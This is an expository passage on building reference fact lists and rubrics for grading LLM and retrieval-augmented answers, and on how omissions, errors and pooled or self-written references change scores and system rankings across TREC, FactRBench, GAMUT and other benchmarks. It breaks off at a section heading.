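Pradeep, Thakur and colleagues (2024), in *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, print all fifteen facts that AutoNuggetizer produced for the question about African rulers and the triangular trade. None mentions rulers who opposed the trade or refused to take part. The sample answer mentions both and gets no credit for either. One of the retrieved passages describes merchants finding new routes around rulers who refused to cooperate, but a NIST assessor gave that passage the lowest relevance grade. This is defensible, since the question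 asks how rulers contributed, but someone who wanted a balanced account would miss these points.

The list also repeats itself. Three of its nine vital facts are about capturing people: rulers captured and sold slaves, they waged wars to capture more, and they captured slaves in raids and wars. An answer that covers this subject well could therefore earn a third of the available credit.

### Automatic lists and human assessors

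For comparison, NIST's assessors made lists in two ways. For 36 questions, they edited a list that AutoNuggetizer had drafted, which took about an hour per question. For another 20, they wrote the list themselves, which took about two and a half hours each. They did the matching by hand in both cases.

The tau of 0.887 for whole systems, reported earlier, comes from the edited lists. Against the lists that people wrote from scratch, fully automatic scoring reached only 0.727. The smaller number of questions explains part of the drop, because a 20-question subset of the edited lists gave 0.826. Pradeep and colleagues suggest that the rest could be due to anchoring, where assessors who start from a machine's draft produce lists that resemble it. The higher figure may therefore make automatic lists look closer to human judgment than they are.

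Automating only the matching worked better than automating the lists as well. With the edited lists, GPT-4o's matching gave an average tau of 0.662 within single questions, up from 0.490 with automatic lists. When Pradeep and colleagues compared all the individual scores across questions and systems, tau rose from 0.328 to 0.599. Much of the disagreement about individual answers therefore came from the lists. This is convenient for a builder with limited staff, because a person needs to prepare each list only once, while the matching is repeated for every answer.

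GPT-4o's individual labels still often differed from the assessors'. On the edited lists, both chose "supported" for 23.8% of the pairs of answers and facts, and both chose "not supported" for 47.6%. The assessors chose "supported" for 35.6% of pairs, and GPT-4o agreed on only about two-thirds of those. GPT-4o also chose "partially supported" more often than the assessors did, for 18.7% of pairs compared with 6.6%. The main score gives no credit for partial support, so this strictness lowers scores, but it needn't change the ranking of systems if it affects them all equally. Only one assessor labelled each question, so we can't tell how often two people would have disagreed.

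### People choosing from the pool

Human assessors can also build the list from a pool of documents. *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which systems wrote reports from news articles in four languages. The pool combined the top three documents cited by each report sentence with the top three from each search run. Assessors noted the useful facts in these documents and chose the ones that a good report should include. If every participating system missed an article, its facts could not get onto the list, and a later system that found the article would get no credit for them.

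The assessors chose facts for a particular reader. For example, a request for a report on the architecture of Machu Picchu came from an archaeologist preparing an expedition. Some requests had the same problem statement but a different reader, so they might need different facts. Even when no reader is stated, whoever chooses the facts assumes one.

Selection also made the lists much shorter. In a dry run, a language model turned the passages that assessors had highlighted into questions for checking reports, and produced an average of 146 per request. In the main evaluation, which used a different set of requests, people chose the facts and wrote the questions, and the average was 16. Short reports were limited to 2,000 characters, or about 14 for each of 146 facts. No report could come close to covering a list that long, so a low coverage score would be a poor measure of its quality.

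Lawrie and colleagues used the human lists to compare automatic and manual grading of the short reports. The automatic grader, which used Llama 3 70B, gave one system a coverage of 0.498, while people gave it 0.227. GPT-4o had been stricter than the assessors in the 2024 evaluation, but here the automatic grader was more generous. It was also more lenient about citations, which contributed to the gap because a fact counted as covered only if the sentence's citations supported it. The tau between the two methods' rankings of systems by coverage was 0.549, well below the figures from 2024.

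### Several models' answers

Language models can also write the reference answers. In *VERIFACT*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced FactRBench, a benchmark with lists of facts from both models and people. For 649 prompts from real users, they collected answers from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1 405B. They split the answers into facts with their own extraction method, checked each fact using Google Search, and pooled the facts that the search results supported.

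For another 447 questions, they took the facts from people's answers on four Reddit forums about science, history, engineering and economics. Each question had at least two answers of 70 words or more, each with more than 35 upvotes. In both sets, they removed open-ended questions, such as one asking for the top ten restaurants in Tokyo, because no list of facts could be complete.

Pooling helps when one model omits a fact that another includes, but it can't supply a fact that all four omit. The search check also removes true facts that the search results don't confirm. The Reddit lists have different gaps, since they contain what volunteers chose to write and other users upvoted. Upvotes apply to a whole answer, so they don't show that every fact in it is necessary.

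Liu and colleagues tested twelve models. The table gives the coverage, in percent, of the four that helped write the pooled lists and the two largest that did not.

| Model | Helped to write the pooled lists | Pooled model answers | Reddit answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 77.13 | 16.54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes | 70.71 | 17.50 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Yes | 69.35 | 15.94 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Yes | 68.40 | 13.75 |
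| Mistral 123B | No | 67.28 | 16.57 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | No | 64.12 | 16.29 |

Liu and colleagues mark the first four scores on the pooled lists as possibly inflated, because those models supplied some of the reference facts. The rankings are consistent with this. The four models score highest of the twelve on the pooled lists, but they rank first, fifth, seventh and ninth on the Reddit lists. But they are also among the strongest models in the test, so they might have led on the pooled lists anyway.

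Helping to write the lists can't explain most of the drop. Mistral 123B contributed nothing to them, yet its coverage fell by 51 points, compared with 61 for GPT-4o. Liu and colleagues think the main reason is that people's answers are more diverse than models'. If so, a model can also benefit from a pooled list it didn't help write, because it tends to mention the same things as the models that did.

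The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source, because the questions differ too. The Reddit questions may need longer explanations or have more possible good answers. The Reddit questions don't seem to have made the models much less accurate. GPT-4o's precision, which Liu and colleagues measured against web pages, fell only from 85.11% to 80.66%. To isolate the source's effect, someone would need to make both kinds of list for the same questions and grade the same answers against each.

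Liu and colleagues warn that facts missing from the lists can make coverage look too low. Missing facts can also make coverage look too high, as they did for Answer B in the bridge example. This is especially likely when an answer resembles the ones used to make the list, because it will tend to omit the same facts.

FactRBench also reports each model's average coverage over all 1,096 prompts, which is 52.42% for GPT-4o. Pooled lists are used for 59% of the prompts. If each source of lists covered the same number of prompts, GPT-4o's average would be 46.8%.

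## Scoring when a good answer is not a fixed list

Liu and colleagues left open-ended questions, like the one about Tokyo restaurants, out of FactRBench, but people do ask them. A grader can handle such questions better if it doesn't use a flat list, in which each fact counts separately and an answer needs every fact to get full marks.

### What a flat list can't express

Grading against a flat list of facts can give an answer the wrong score even when every fact on the list is true. Suppose someone asks which traditional dishes use a certain ingredient, and the reference names seven. An answer that names two of them may be all the person wanted, but its coverage score is only 2/7.

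Facts also differ in importance. In the bridge example, the ban on motor vehicles and the cost of the repair each counted for 1/6 of coverage, though only the ban affects a driver's plans. Grading can also miss connections between facts. An answer could get full credit for mentioning the cracks and the closure without saying that the cracks led to the closure.

The order of events matters as well. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) gives an example in which Mike is violent towards Amy, who breaks up with him and later goes out with John. Moving the outing to the start keeps every event but suggests that the outing provoked the violence. Zheng and colleagues made such texts from 1,303 summaries of books and TV episodes, using GPT-4o-mini to split each summary into events and write new versions with the events in a different order.

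FActScore, which checks each claim separately, scored an accurate summary above a reordered one 50.45% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The same model judging the whole text at once did so 64.23% of the time, the best result of the 17 graders tested. Grading the whole text therefore detected some of the reordering, but not reliably.

### Five types of item

Meta's GAMUT benchmark addresses these problems by using one format to describe a good answer and another to grade it. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) describe the answer in a "meta-rubric" with five types of item. Each item belongs to one of three tiers: Answer-Critical for essential content, Valuable for content that clearly improves the answer, and Context for helpful background. Fixed rules then turn the items into a flat list of checks for the judge.

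| Item type | Example | Resulting checks |
|---|---|---|
| Simple knowledge | The name of a dish | One check |
| Strict list, where every item is necessary | The core ingredients of a dish | One check per item |
| Flexible list, where any few items will do | Dishes that use an ingredient | One or two checks for a minimum number, plus extra credit one tier lower |
| Process, where order matters | How an object reached its modern form | One check per step, plus a check of the order |
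| Relationship | Why a lead-based glaze runs during firing | One check for the related thing, plus one for each aspect of the connection |

Optional steps in a process go one tier lower than the necessary ones. If there are any, a second check of the order covers the full sequence, also one tier lower. A pattern across the items of a list or process, called a "meta-insight", gets its own check. For example, cooks may make a dish with several different meats, all of them red.

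The order checks fail an answer only if the steps it includes are in the wrong order, not if steps are missing. Taken literally, they pass an answer that gives only one step. The separate checks for each step have to detect the missing ones.

Some evidence supports using structure to write the criteria, but not to grade with them. In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a model write criteria either as a tree of topics and subtopics or as a flat list. The tree recovered more of the experts' criteria, but when the flat method got the same number of model calls, the gap was only 0.6 points according to one judge and 2.8 according to another.

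Grading through the tree did worse than checking every criterion. When answers had faults in several branches, a judge that first picked out suspicious branches found exactly the right set of faults 16.4% of the time, compared with 23.9% for a judge that checked every criterion. If the first judge wrongly ruled out a branch, it missed all the faults inside. Checking every criterion while also showing the judge the topics above it worked best. GAMUT makes each check understandable on its own, which keeps the judge from skipping branches but may lose some of the context those topics provide.

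### Seven acceptable dishes

Suppose the seven dishes form an Answer-Critical flexible list. The rules produce one Answer-Critical check, "mention at least 2 of the following", which names all seven. They also produce seven Valuable checks, one for each dish. For lists of more than seven items, GAMUT replaces the individual checks with higher minimums, such as five items and then all twelve for a twelve-item list, so that one long list doesn't fill the rubric.

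| Dishes in the answer | "At least 2" check | Valuable checks met | Coverage of a flat list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two from the list | Met | 2 of 7 | 0.29 |
| All seven | Met | 7 of 7 | 1.00 |
| Two from the list and a valid eighth | Met | 2 of 7 | 0.29 |
| One from the list and a valid eighth | Partly met | 1 of 7 | 0.14 |
| Two valid dishes, neither on the list | Missing | 0 of 7 | 0 |

The first answer now meets the main requirement, as it would with any two of the seven dishes. Chen and colleagues say that naming a dish outside the list neither helps nor hurts. This is true of the third answer, but the last two fail an Answer-Critical check even though each names two valid dishes. The check's wording can't make up for an incomplete list, because the rules forbid "etc." and require the check to name every acceptable option.

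Other graders use a simpler version of the same idea. *On the Evaluation of Machine-Generated Reports* (2024) represents each reference fact as a question with a set of allowable answers. If "June" is acceptable, the set must also include "26 June", so the judge can tell it from a wrong date such as "12 June". In the TREC evaluation of multilingual reports, Lawrie and colleagues gave full credit for any one answer in the set. This works when one example is enough, but when a good report should give two, a report with only one still gets full credit, and further examples don't raise the score.

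### Penalising contradictions

GAMUT's checks aren't strictly yes-or-no, because the judge chooses one of four verdicts. With M checks met, P partly met, S missing and C contradicted, the score for a tier is:

s = (M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C)

The score runs from −1 to 1. A contradiction subtracts two points and counts as two checks in the denominator. The table shows three possible answers to a question with six Answer-Critical checks.

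| Answer | Met | Missing | Contradicted | Coverage | Tier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0.67 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
| Confidently wrong | 4 | 0 | 2 | 0.67 | 0/8 = 0 |
| One mistake | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0.83 | 3/7 = 0.43 |

The first two answers have the same coverage but very different tier scores, because the tier score penalizes mistakes heavily. The answer with one mistake gets five of the six facts right, yet it scores below the 0.50 that an answer would get for giving three facts and omitting the rest.

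The overall score is a weighted average of the tiers, with weights of 0.6 for Answer-Critical, 0.3 for Valuable and 0.1 for Context. If a question has no checks in one tier, the others share its weight. When all three tiers are present, an answer that meets every Answer-Critical check and nothing else scores 0.6. If the seven dishes were the whole rubric, and the other two tiers shared the Context weight in proportion to their own weights, an answer naming two dishes would score 0.76.

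A builder can choose a milder penalty for contradictions than GAMUT's. Redpine, a company whose product searches scientific papers, uses one in its evaluation, *Leveraging a four-quadrant approach for evaluating Redpine Science* (Dorm and Vesterbacka, 2026). The score is the harmonic mean of coverage and the share of required claims that the answer doesn't contradict. An answer that states two of three claims and omits the third gets 0.80. If it contradicts the third instead, it gets 0.67. The same change lowers the score from 0.67 to 0 under GAMUT's formula.

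Heavy penalties make errors in the reference distort scores more. If all six reference facts about the Marle Bridge were in one tier, Answer A would score 2/7, or 0.29, because its correct reopening month contradicts the reference. Answer B, which copies the wrong month, would score 1. If the month in the reference were corrected, A would score 0.83 and B 0.43.

### Whether structure improves the grade

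Chen and colleagues report that 98% of GAMUT's questions need more than simple facts, and they argue that a flat list would be wrong for all of these. That overstates the case, because a strict list is already a set of separate facts that an answer must contain. Flexible lists, which appear in 86% of the questions, are a better argument for structured grading. Processes appear in 17% and relationships in 6%. Chen and colleagues don't compare GAMUT scores with flat scores for the same answers, so we can't tell from their results how much the structure changes the scores.

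*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) makes such a comparison for long research reports. Its reference for each report is a tree of linked Wikipedia topics, with about 306 checks. Three experts rated 72 reports, and Huang and colleagues turned the judge's verdicts on the same reports into scores in several ways. Flat coverage had an average rank correlation of 0.597 with the experts' overall ratings, where 1 means the same order. A score that rewarded covering many branches and following connected topics within them raised the correlation to 0.833. Simply giving the tree's three levels equal weight raised it to 0.718, about half of that gain.

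Qian and colleagues found no such benefit. Combining criterion scores through the tree slightly reduced how often the grade picked the better of two answers, from 73.2% to 72.6% with one judge and from 73.0% to 71.3% with another. The findings may differ because the Wikipedia trees are lopsided, with about 80% of their checks at the deepest level, so flat coverage mostly measures remote details. GAMUT has about 15 checks per question, spread fairly evenly over the top two tiers, so weighting may matter less there.

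Splitting a relationship into independent checks also means that an answer could name the wrong glaze and still get credit for explaining why the right one runs. In *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) reduce credit in such cases. If a prerequisite fails outright, the check that depends on it keeps 60% or 20% of its credit, depending on how strong the dependency is. A small model trained on these scores averaged 72.6 on three benchmarks, compared with 66.4 after training on flat scores. A stricter rule that gave dependent checks no credit when a prerequisite failed did worse than flat scoring, at 64.0, perhaps because one mistaken verdict could then cancel several correct ones.

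### Results and choice of judge

GAMUT has 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. In one, the wearer photographs jollof rice and asks what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it. The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It missed 29.2% of the checks and contradicted 4.1%. When Chen and colleagues named the subject in the question and removed the photograph, its score rose to 73.7%, so part of the shortfall came from failing to recognise what was in the photograph.

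Gemini 3.1 Pro was also the main judge. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models in the same order, with scores within 1.8 points of Gemini's. A weaker judge, Qwen3-VL 235B, kept roughly the same order but gave higher scores. It scored its own answers 11.0 points higher than Gemini did, its largest increase for any model, compared with an average increase of 6.5 for models from other companies. Chen and colleagues conclude that no judge favoured its own answers, but the larger increase could be favouritism. Alternatively, the judge may have overlooked contradictions, which would help the two Qwen models most because they had the highest contradiction rates.

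Agreement between models doesn't establish that people would give the same verdicts. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) provides separate evidence that Gemini 3.1 Pro is good at checking single criteria. On research reports, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on met and unmet criteria) was 94.7%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% against the same final labels.

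GAMUT's judge has a harder task. Its minimum-number and order checks each involve several items, whereas Peng and colleagues removed criteria that combined several independent conditions. GAMUT's prompt also gives the judge the whole list at once, and Peng and colleagues found that checking several criteria in one call reduced accuracy. Finer verdicts are harder too. When Huang and colleagues made "partly satisfied" a separate verdict, Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with human labels fell from 0.893 to 0.806, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

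### The options its builders found

GAMUT's structure avoids penalizing an answer for leaving out items it didn't need, but it can't include a dish, a step or a whole topic that its builders never found.

Gemini 3.1 Pro searched the web and drafted each rubric. To catch missing facts, it then reviewed its draft and flagged lists that looked incomplete. Following its prompt, it searched again from scratch to avoid "anchoring bias" from a flawed draft, then combined the new facts with the valid parts of the draft. A small in-house team revised the result. Pradeep and colleagues suspected the same bias in NIST's edited lists.

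The second search is only partly independent, because the same model does it with the draft still in its prompt. Chen and colleagues used a single round of this refinement because a second round changed little. That suggests the model had stopped finding new facts, but there may have been others it couldn't find.

Using a different judge can't reveal these gaps, because all three judges used the same rubrics. It also can't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro came first partly because it had drafted those rubrics. A better test is to have another model build the reference. Huang and colleagues did this for ten of their cases, which Claude Opus 4.8 had originally built. When Kimi K2.6 wrote new questions and checks, Claude Opus 5 still came first among four models, but its lead over Grok 4.5 fell from 5.6 points to 2.6.

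## Correct content that the reference leaves out

Some answers will contain correct and relevant content that isn't on the list of reference facts, no matter how a builder makes the list. The claims about pedestrians and the bus in the bridge example are content of this kind. Such content doesn't raise an answer's coverage score, and it lowers the precision score because it is counted as an error.

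### Lost credit and false errors

Suppose an answer gives four of six reference facts and nothing else. Its coverage is 4/6, its precision is 4/4 and its F1 is 0.80. If the writer adds two true facts that the reference lacks, coverage stays at 4/6, but precision falls to 4/6 and F1 falls to 0.67. The answer is now better for the reader, but it gets the same grade as it would if the two additions were false.

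### Short answers that references reject

The problem is easiest to measure with short answers, because each usually makes one claim that a person can look up. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* measures it for factual questions whose reference is a list of acceptable answers. A judge with only the references to check against gave yes-or-no verdicts on 624 answers used for development. It accepted 5 wrong answers and rejected 66 correct ones, mostly where the references were incomplete. The judge was therefore reliable when it accepted an answer, but much less so when it rejected one.

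Some of these answers came from EVOUNA, a dataset that labels answers by whether they agree with its references. 26 of them are labeled incorrect in EVOUNA, but the study's annotators found them factually correct. A perfect judge would have given these 26 answers a mean score of 1. Judges with only the references gave mean scores of 0.291 to 0.339, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.645 to 0.780.

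That comparison favours the judges with retrieved facts, because all 26 are correct answers that grading against the references had missed. A judge that accepted everything would also have scored 1. The researchers therefore ran a second test on 998 new answers, half marked correct in EVOUNA and half marked incorrect. Annotators looked up the facts for 400 of these without seeing the references. The researchers estimate that about 30% of the answers marked incorrect in EVOUNA were correct, and about 4% of those marked correct were wrong.

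Not all of that 30% comes from omissions. One outdated reference list still has Cleveland as the largest city in Ohio, so a judge rejected "Columbus". For a question about where in Australia the character Dame Edna Everage comes from, the list has only Moonee Ponds, a suburb of Melbourne, and the judge rejected "Melbourne".

The study's own grader, FactForm, accepts an answer that matches a reference unless the answer also contains a serious error. If the answer doesn't match, FactForm checks it against a short note that a model has written from Wikipedia. The model searches using only the question, so the answer can't influence what it finds. If the note doesn't settle it, the judge can use its own knowledge. The table compares FactForm with three judges that had only the references.

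| Grader | Average score withheld from correct answers | Average score given to incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| FactForm | 0.082 | 0.073 |
| Yes-or-no judge | 0.198 | 0.027 |
| Five-point judge | 0.161 | 0.071 |
| Judge giving any score from 0 to 1 | 0.169 | 0.062 |

FactForm treats correct answers much more fairly than the yes-or-no judge does, but it also gives wrong answers more credit. For example, the reference answer for a gale's number on the Beaufort scale is 8, but FactForm also accepted 9 because a loosely worded note described a gale as forces 8 and 9. Among the answers EVOUNA marks correct, the yes-or-no judge was more accurate, with an average error of 0.192 compared with FactForm's 0.244. Extra evidence therefore helps most when the references are incomplete, and may not be worth the effort when they are complete.

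The result also depends on the judge model. The table's figures come from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. With GPT-6.1 Terra, FactForm was still better than the reference-only judges at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, but its average error was no lower. The study covers only short English answers and uses Wikipedia as its only outside source.

### Long answers and the "not supported" label

A long answer makes dozens of claims, so many more of them can fall outside the reference. Jafari and colleagues try to make the reference broad enough by building it from search results. Their system retrieves documents about the question, from Wikipedia for biographies and from Google Search for LongFact, a set of prompts on 38 topics. A model extracts short facts from the documents, and the system merges near-duplicates. A judge then rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for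 salience, meaning how central the fact is to the topic. The ratings determine each fact's weight:

importance = α × (relevance − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (salience − 1) ÷ 4

weighted coverage = total importance of the covered facts ÷ total importance of all reference facts

The constants α and β set how much each rating counts, and both are 1 in the combined score. In the bridge example, suppose a judge rates the ban on motor vehicles 5 for both relevance and salience, and the cost of the repair 3 for relevance and 2 for salience. The ban has an importance of 2, and the cost has an importance of 0.75. If these were the only reference facts, an answer that gave only the ban would have a weighted coverage of 2/2.75, or 0.73, compared with 0.50 without weights.

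Weighting can't make up for omissions, because both totals include only facts in the reference. If the search misses the free ferry, the ferry gets no weight, however useful it would be to someone on foot.

Jafari and colleagues tested six models on three sets of prompts. The third set, LongForm, has varied prompts that a model wrote from existing texts. The table gives the range of the models' scores when all reference facts count equally.

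| Prompts | Average number of reference facts | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 11.4 | 6.3–14.1% | 3.0–10.9% |
| LongFact | 7.4 | 28.6–38.6% | 30.3–44.4% |
| LongForm | 10.2 | 20.1–33.4% | 4.4–8.5% |

For every model and every set of prompts, "not supported" was the largest class of claims, ahead of "supported" and "contradicted". This class mixes false claims with true ones that the retrieved documents don't mention. It may also include claims that the documents support but the judge failed to match to them. Jafari and colleagues conclude that factual errors arise more often from a lack of support than from contradiction, but a claim that is missing from a few documents isn't necessarily an error.

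They don't report how many of the unsupported claims were true. In the medical-records study by Cahoon and colleagues, nearly all the extra statements were true, but those systems worked from the patient's record. The share of true claims is probably lower for models writing biographies from memory.

The same uncertainty affects the paper's broader conclusion that models do much better on precision than on coverage. The scores fit that conclusion for biographies and LongForm, but on LongFact three of the six models score higher on coverage. If the judge labelled any true claims "not supported", correcting those labels would raise precision, so the size of the gap between precision and coverage is unknown.

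### Two lists from the same passages

Two readers of the same passages can list different facts, so retrieval isn't the only source of gaps. *Conversational Gold* (Abbasiantaeb, Lupart and colleagues, 2025) compares human and model lists from a TREC evaluation of conversational search, where systems tailor their answers to what they know about the user. For 79 user questions, NIST's assessors marked the useful facts in relevant passages, and GPT-4o then did the same for those passages.

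| | Assessors | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2,279 | 6,680 |
| Facts after removing duplicates | 1,201 | 3,760 |
| Average length in words, before removing duplicates | 32 | 14 |

The raw counts exaggerate the difference because GPT-4o split the text into smaller pieces. Multiplying each count by the average length of its pieces gives about 91,000 words for GPT-4o and 74,000 for the assessors, so GPT-4o's total is only 24% higher.

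Even so, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues count 2,491 of GPT-4o's facts, or 37%, as new. The true number could be higher, because they counted a fact as partly matching even if it shared only a word or two with a human one. It could be lower, because a passage the assessors didn't mark may repeat a fact they marked elsewhere. A new fact also isn't necessarily one the answer needed, because the assessors may have seen it and decided that a good answer could leave it out.

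The choice of list also changed the ranking of systems. Kendall's tau between the rankings from the two original lists was 0.731 for coverage and 0.649 for precision, so about one pair of systems in seven changed order on coverage and about one in six on precision. The automatic system with the highest coverage on the human list fell to seventh on GPT-4o's list, and the fourth-place system rose to first. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026) reports a similar tau of 0.734 between coverage rankings from human lists and from its own automatic lists, using TREC's multilingual reports.

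Missing facts can't explain all of this reshuffling. In the *Conversational Gold* rankings, a small language model matched the facts in each answer to those on the list. When GPT-4o instead looked for each listed fact in the whole answer, the same system ranked first with both lists. Removing duplicates from the human list also changed the precision ranking (tau of 0.591) more than switching to GPT-4o's list did.

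### Whether omissions cancel out in a ranking

A builder who only wants to rank systems might argue that the reference's omissions don't matter, because every system loses credit for the same missing facts. On this view, the scores may be too low, but the ranking should still be right.

This would be true on average if the reference were a random sample of all the relevant facts. Coverage of the sample would then be a fair estimate of coverage of the full set, and precision would shrink by the same factor for every system. On a single question with ten randomly chosen facts, a system that covers half of all the relevant facts would still typically score about 0.16 too high or too low by chance. Averaged over 100 such questions, the typical error would fall to about 0.016.

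*Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes the same condition for search engines, where assessors can judge only some of the documents. Leaving a large share unjudged isn't necessarily a problem, as long as the judged documents are an unbiased sample of the relevant ones. The paper warns that old collections may be biased against new techniques, which tend to find documents that nobody judged.

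The facts listed in a reference aren't a random sample of the relevant facts, and systems differ in how much correct content they include beyond that list. Suppose a question has twenty relevant facts and the reference lists ten of them. Three systems each make ten claims, and every true claim states one relevant fact.

| | Reference facts | Other true facts | False claims | Coverage and precision against the reference | True coverage | True precision |
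|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| System Y | 6 | 1 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| System Z | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.90 |

X ranks above Y under both standards because each answer has one true fact that the reference lacks. Z has three such facts, so it ranks below X when graded against the reference but above it when graded against the truth. Y and Z get the same grade against the reference, although Y makes three times as many false claims as Z.

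Counting the correct content that the reference leaves out would reverse the ranking of two systems if the lower-ranked one's advantage in that content is larger than the other's measured lead. Close comparisons are the easiest to reverse. For example, relabelling nine answers in Zhang's 60-row check changed the order of the grading designs.

#### Rankings that held

*Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (2022) tested a collection from the late 1990s, whose assessors had never seen results from modern search systems. The new systems found unjudged documents, but when assessors judged them, the vast majority were irrelevant. Adding these judgments left the ranking of the systems almost the same, with a tau above 0.99 between the old and new rankings. The missing judgments did little harm because there were few relevant documents left to find, which isn't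 true of a fact list that omits a third of the useful material.

Model rankings can also stay mostly the same when the reference leaves out many correct answers. In *What Does Your Short-Answer VQA Score Actually Measure?*, Ye, Niu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to recheck answers marked wrong on six benchmarks of questions about images. Many were correct but worded differently from the reference, such as "Air France" where the reference had "Airfrance". The corrections changed the ranking of four openly available models on only two benchmarks, and each time two adjacent models swapped places.

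One of the swaps was on the TextVQA benchmark, where Llama 3.2 initially led InternVL3 by 1.3 points. Rechecking raised Llama 3.2's score by 3.4 points and InternVL3's by 4.9. InternVL3 moved narrowly ahead because its extra gain of 1.5 points was larger than Llama 3.2's lead.

Using many references makes a ranking more stable. *Khmer PFGen-Bench* (Loem, Imajo and colleagues, 2026) scored 19 models on 50 questions in Khmer, with an average of 365 model-written references per question. Rankings from different sets of references had a correlation of at least 0.95. But the score partly depends on how much of an answer's wording appears in the references, so it penalises content that they lack.

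#### Rankings that changed

Omissions don't cancel out when they favour one style of answer. In *One Fact, Many Places*, Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined a benchmark that asks systems to cite the passages and images that support an answer. The benchmark accepts only the sources its annotators listed, but a long document often gives the same fact in several places.

Yuan and colleagues rescored 91 systems on 200 questions. When they stopped counting valid but unlisted citations as errors, the ranking barely changed (tau = 0.97). When they also gave a system credit for a listed source if its other citations covered the same facts, this reversed the order of 11.4% of pairs among the 65 strongest systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 9th to 19th, and a version of Qwen2.5 14B trained for the task rose from 20th to 4th.

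The original score rewarded systems for citing every listed copy of a fact. Claude and GPT-4.1 mini, whose score also fell, cited about five sources per question, while the specially trained Qwen models cited two or fewer. A larger set of questions wouldn't remove the advantage of citing more sources, because the difference in citation style is consistent.

A reference can also favour the system it came from. In *Same Output, Different Gold*, Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji (2026) studied a dataset in which people marked personal information in customer-service texts. They treated two annotators' work as if it came from competing systems. The first annotator led by 2.8 F1 points when scored against the dataset's official reference, but the two were almost level, at 86.7 and 86.8, when scored against an independent expert's labels. The official reference had nearly always kept the first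 annotator's version when the two disagreed and nobody reviewed the case.

Language models can gain the same advantage. Loem and colleagues found that a model's own references raise its score, so they exclude those references when scoring that model. The pooled lists in FactRBench could have similarly helped the four models that supplied their facts.

The form-grading study found a similar bias when comparing ways to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. Rejecting a correct answer gives an advantage to whichever method assigned it the lower probability. With human labels on 134 answers, the model's own stated confidence scored slightly better than each of three alternatives. Exact matching against the references reversed all three comparisons. The reversals remained when judges had only the references, but disappeared when judges had separately collected facts.

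As in TREC's 2024 evaluation, scores that rank systems well can still be unreliable for single answers. Loem and colleagues' ranking of models correlated at 0.94 with a native speaker's ratings. But when they compared leading models' answers to the same question, the native speaker preferred the higher-scoring answer only slightly more often than chance.

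## References that are wrong, one-sided or known in advance

Adding facts to a reference list can fill gaps, but it doesn't remove wrong facts already there. It also doesn't help if all the facts come from one way of solving a problem, or if developers have built a system around the same list.

### A missing rule in a tax calculation

*Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (Xiao and Cai, 2026) audited nine public benchmarks that test whether models can apply written rules to individual cases. One of them, RuleArena Tax, asks how much tax a person owes or gets back. On one line of the tax form, the filer must subtract one amount from another and enter zero if the result is negative. The program that computed the reference answers left out the zero rule. In one case it carried −$1,090 forward, which made the reference answer a refund of $387, but with the rule applied the person owes $703.

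Restoring the rule changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. Xiao and Cai then rescored the answers that three models had already given.

| Model | Accepted with the original references | Accepted with the corrected references |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 241 | 261 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 209 | 224 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 195 | 220 |

Correcting the reference left the ranking unchanged but cut Haiku's lead over Gemma from 14 answers to 4. Gemma gained 25 correct answers out of a possible 27 and Haiku gained 16, so the error had most hurt the model that got these cases right most often. Haiku also lost the mark for one answer, because other steps in it had happened to lead to the reference's original, wrong total.

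Re-running the program that generated a reference answer won't reveal an error in the program, because it makes the same mistake again. In one reference answer in OpenExempt, a benchmark about bankruptcy, a certain exemption can protect at most $4,450 of an $8,200 car, but in a later answer the same exemption protects the whole car. Conflicts like this affect 33 of the 100 records in that part of the benchmark, and re-running the code reproduces the published figures.

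OpenExempt also gives models some of its reference answers as solved steps. Xiao and Cai tested the effect on 69 cases, using a modified version of the task. Haiku got 50 right with the published amounts, 68 with recalculated amounts and 69 with none. The other two models did about as well with the published amounts as with the recalculated ones, so the harm depends on how much a model relies on the steps.

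A low score can also come from a fault in the scoring program rather than in the reference. On another tax benchmark, the program deleted decimal points, so it read $259,487.13 as 25,948,713. Fixing this and an error in how it handled zeros raised the number of accepted answers for each of the three models from 8 or 9 out of 96 to between 87 and 91.

Xiao and Cai chose their benchmarks and many of their cases deliberately, so the audit doesn't show how common such errors are. Before releasing *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a set of questions on Islamic scholarship, its developers had experts check suspect items. The experts corrected 112 questions, or 3.2% of the total, and 78 of the corrections clarified, completed or corrected a reference answer.

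### Finding faulty items from the pattern of answers

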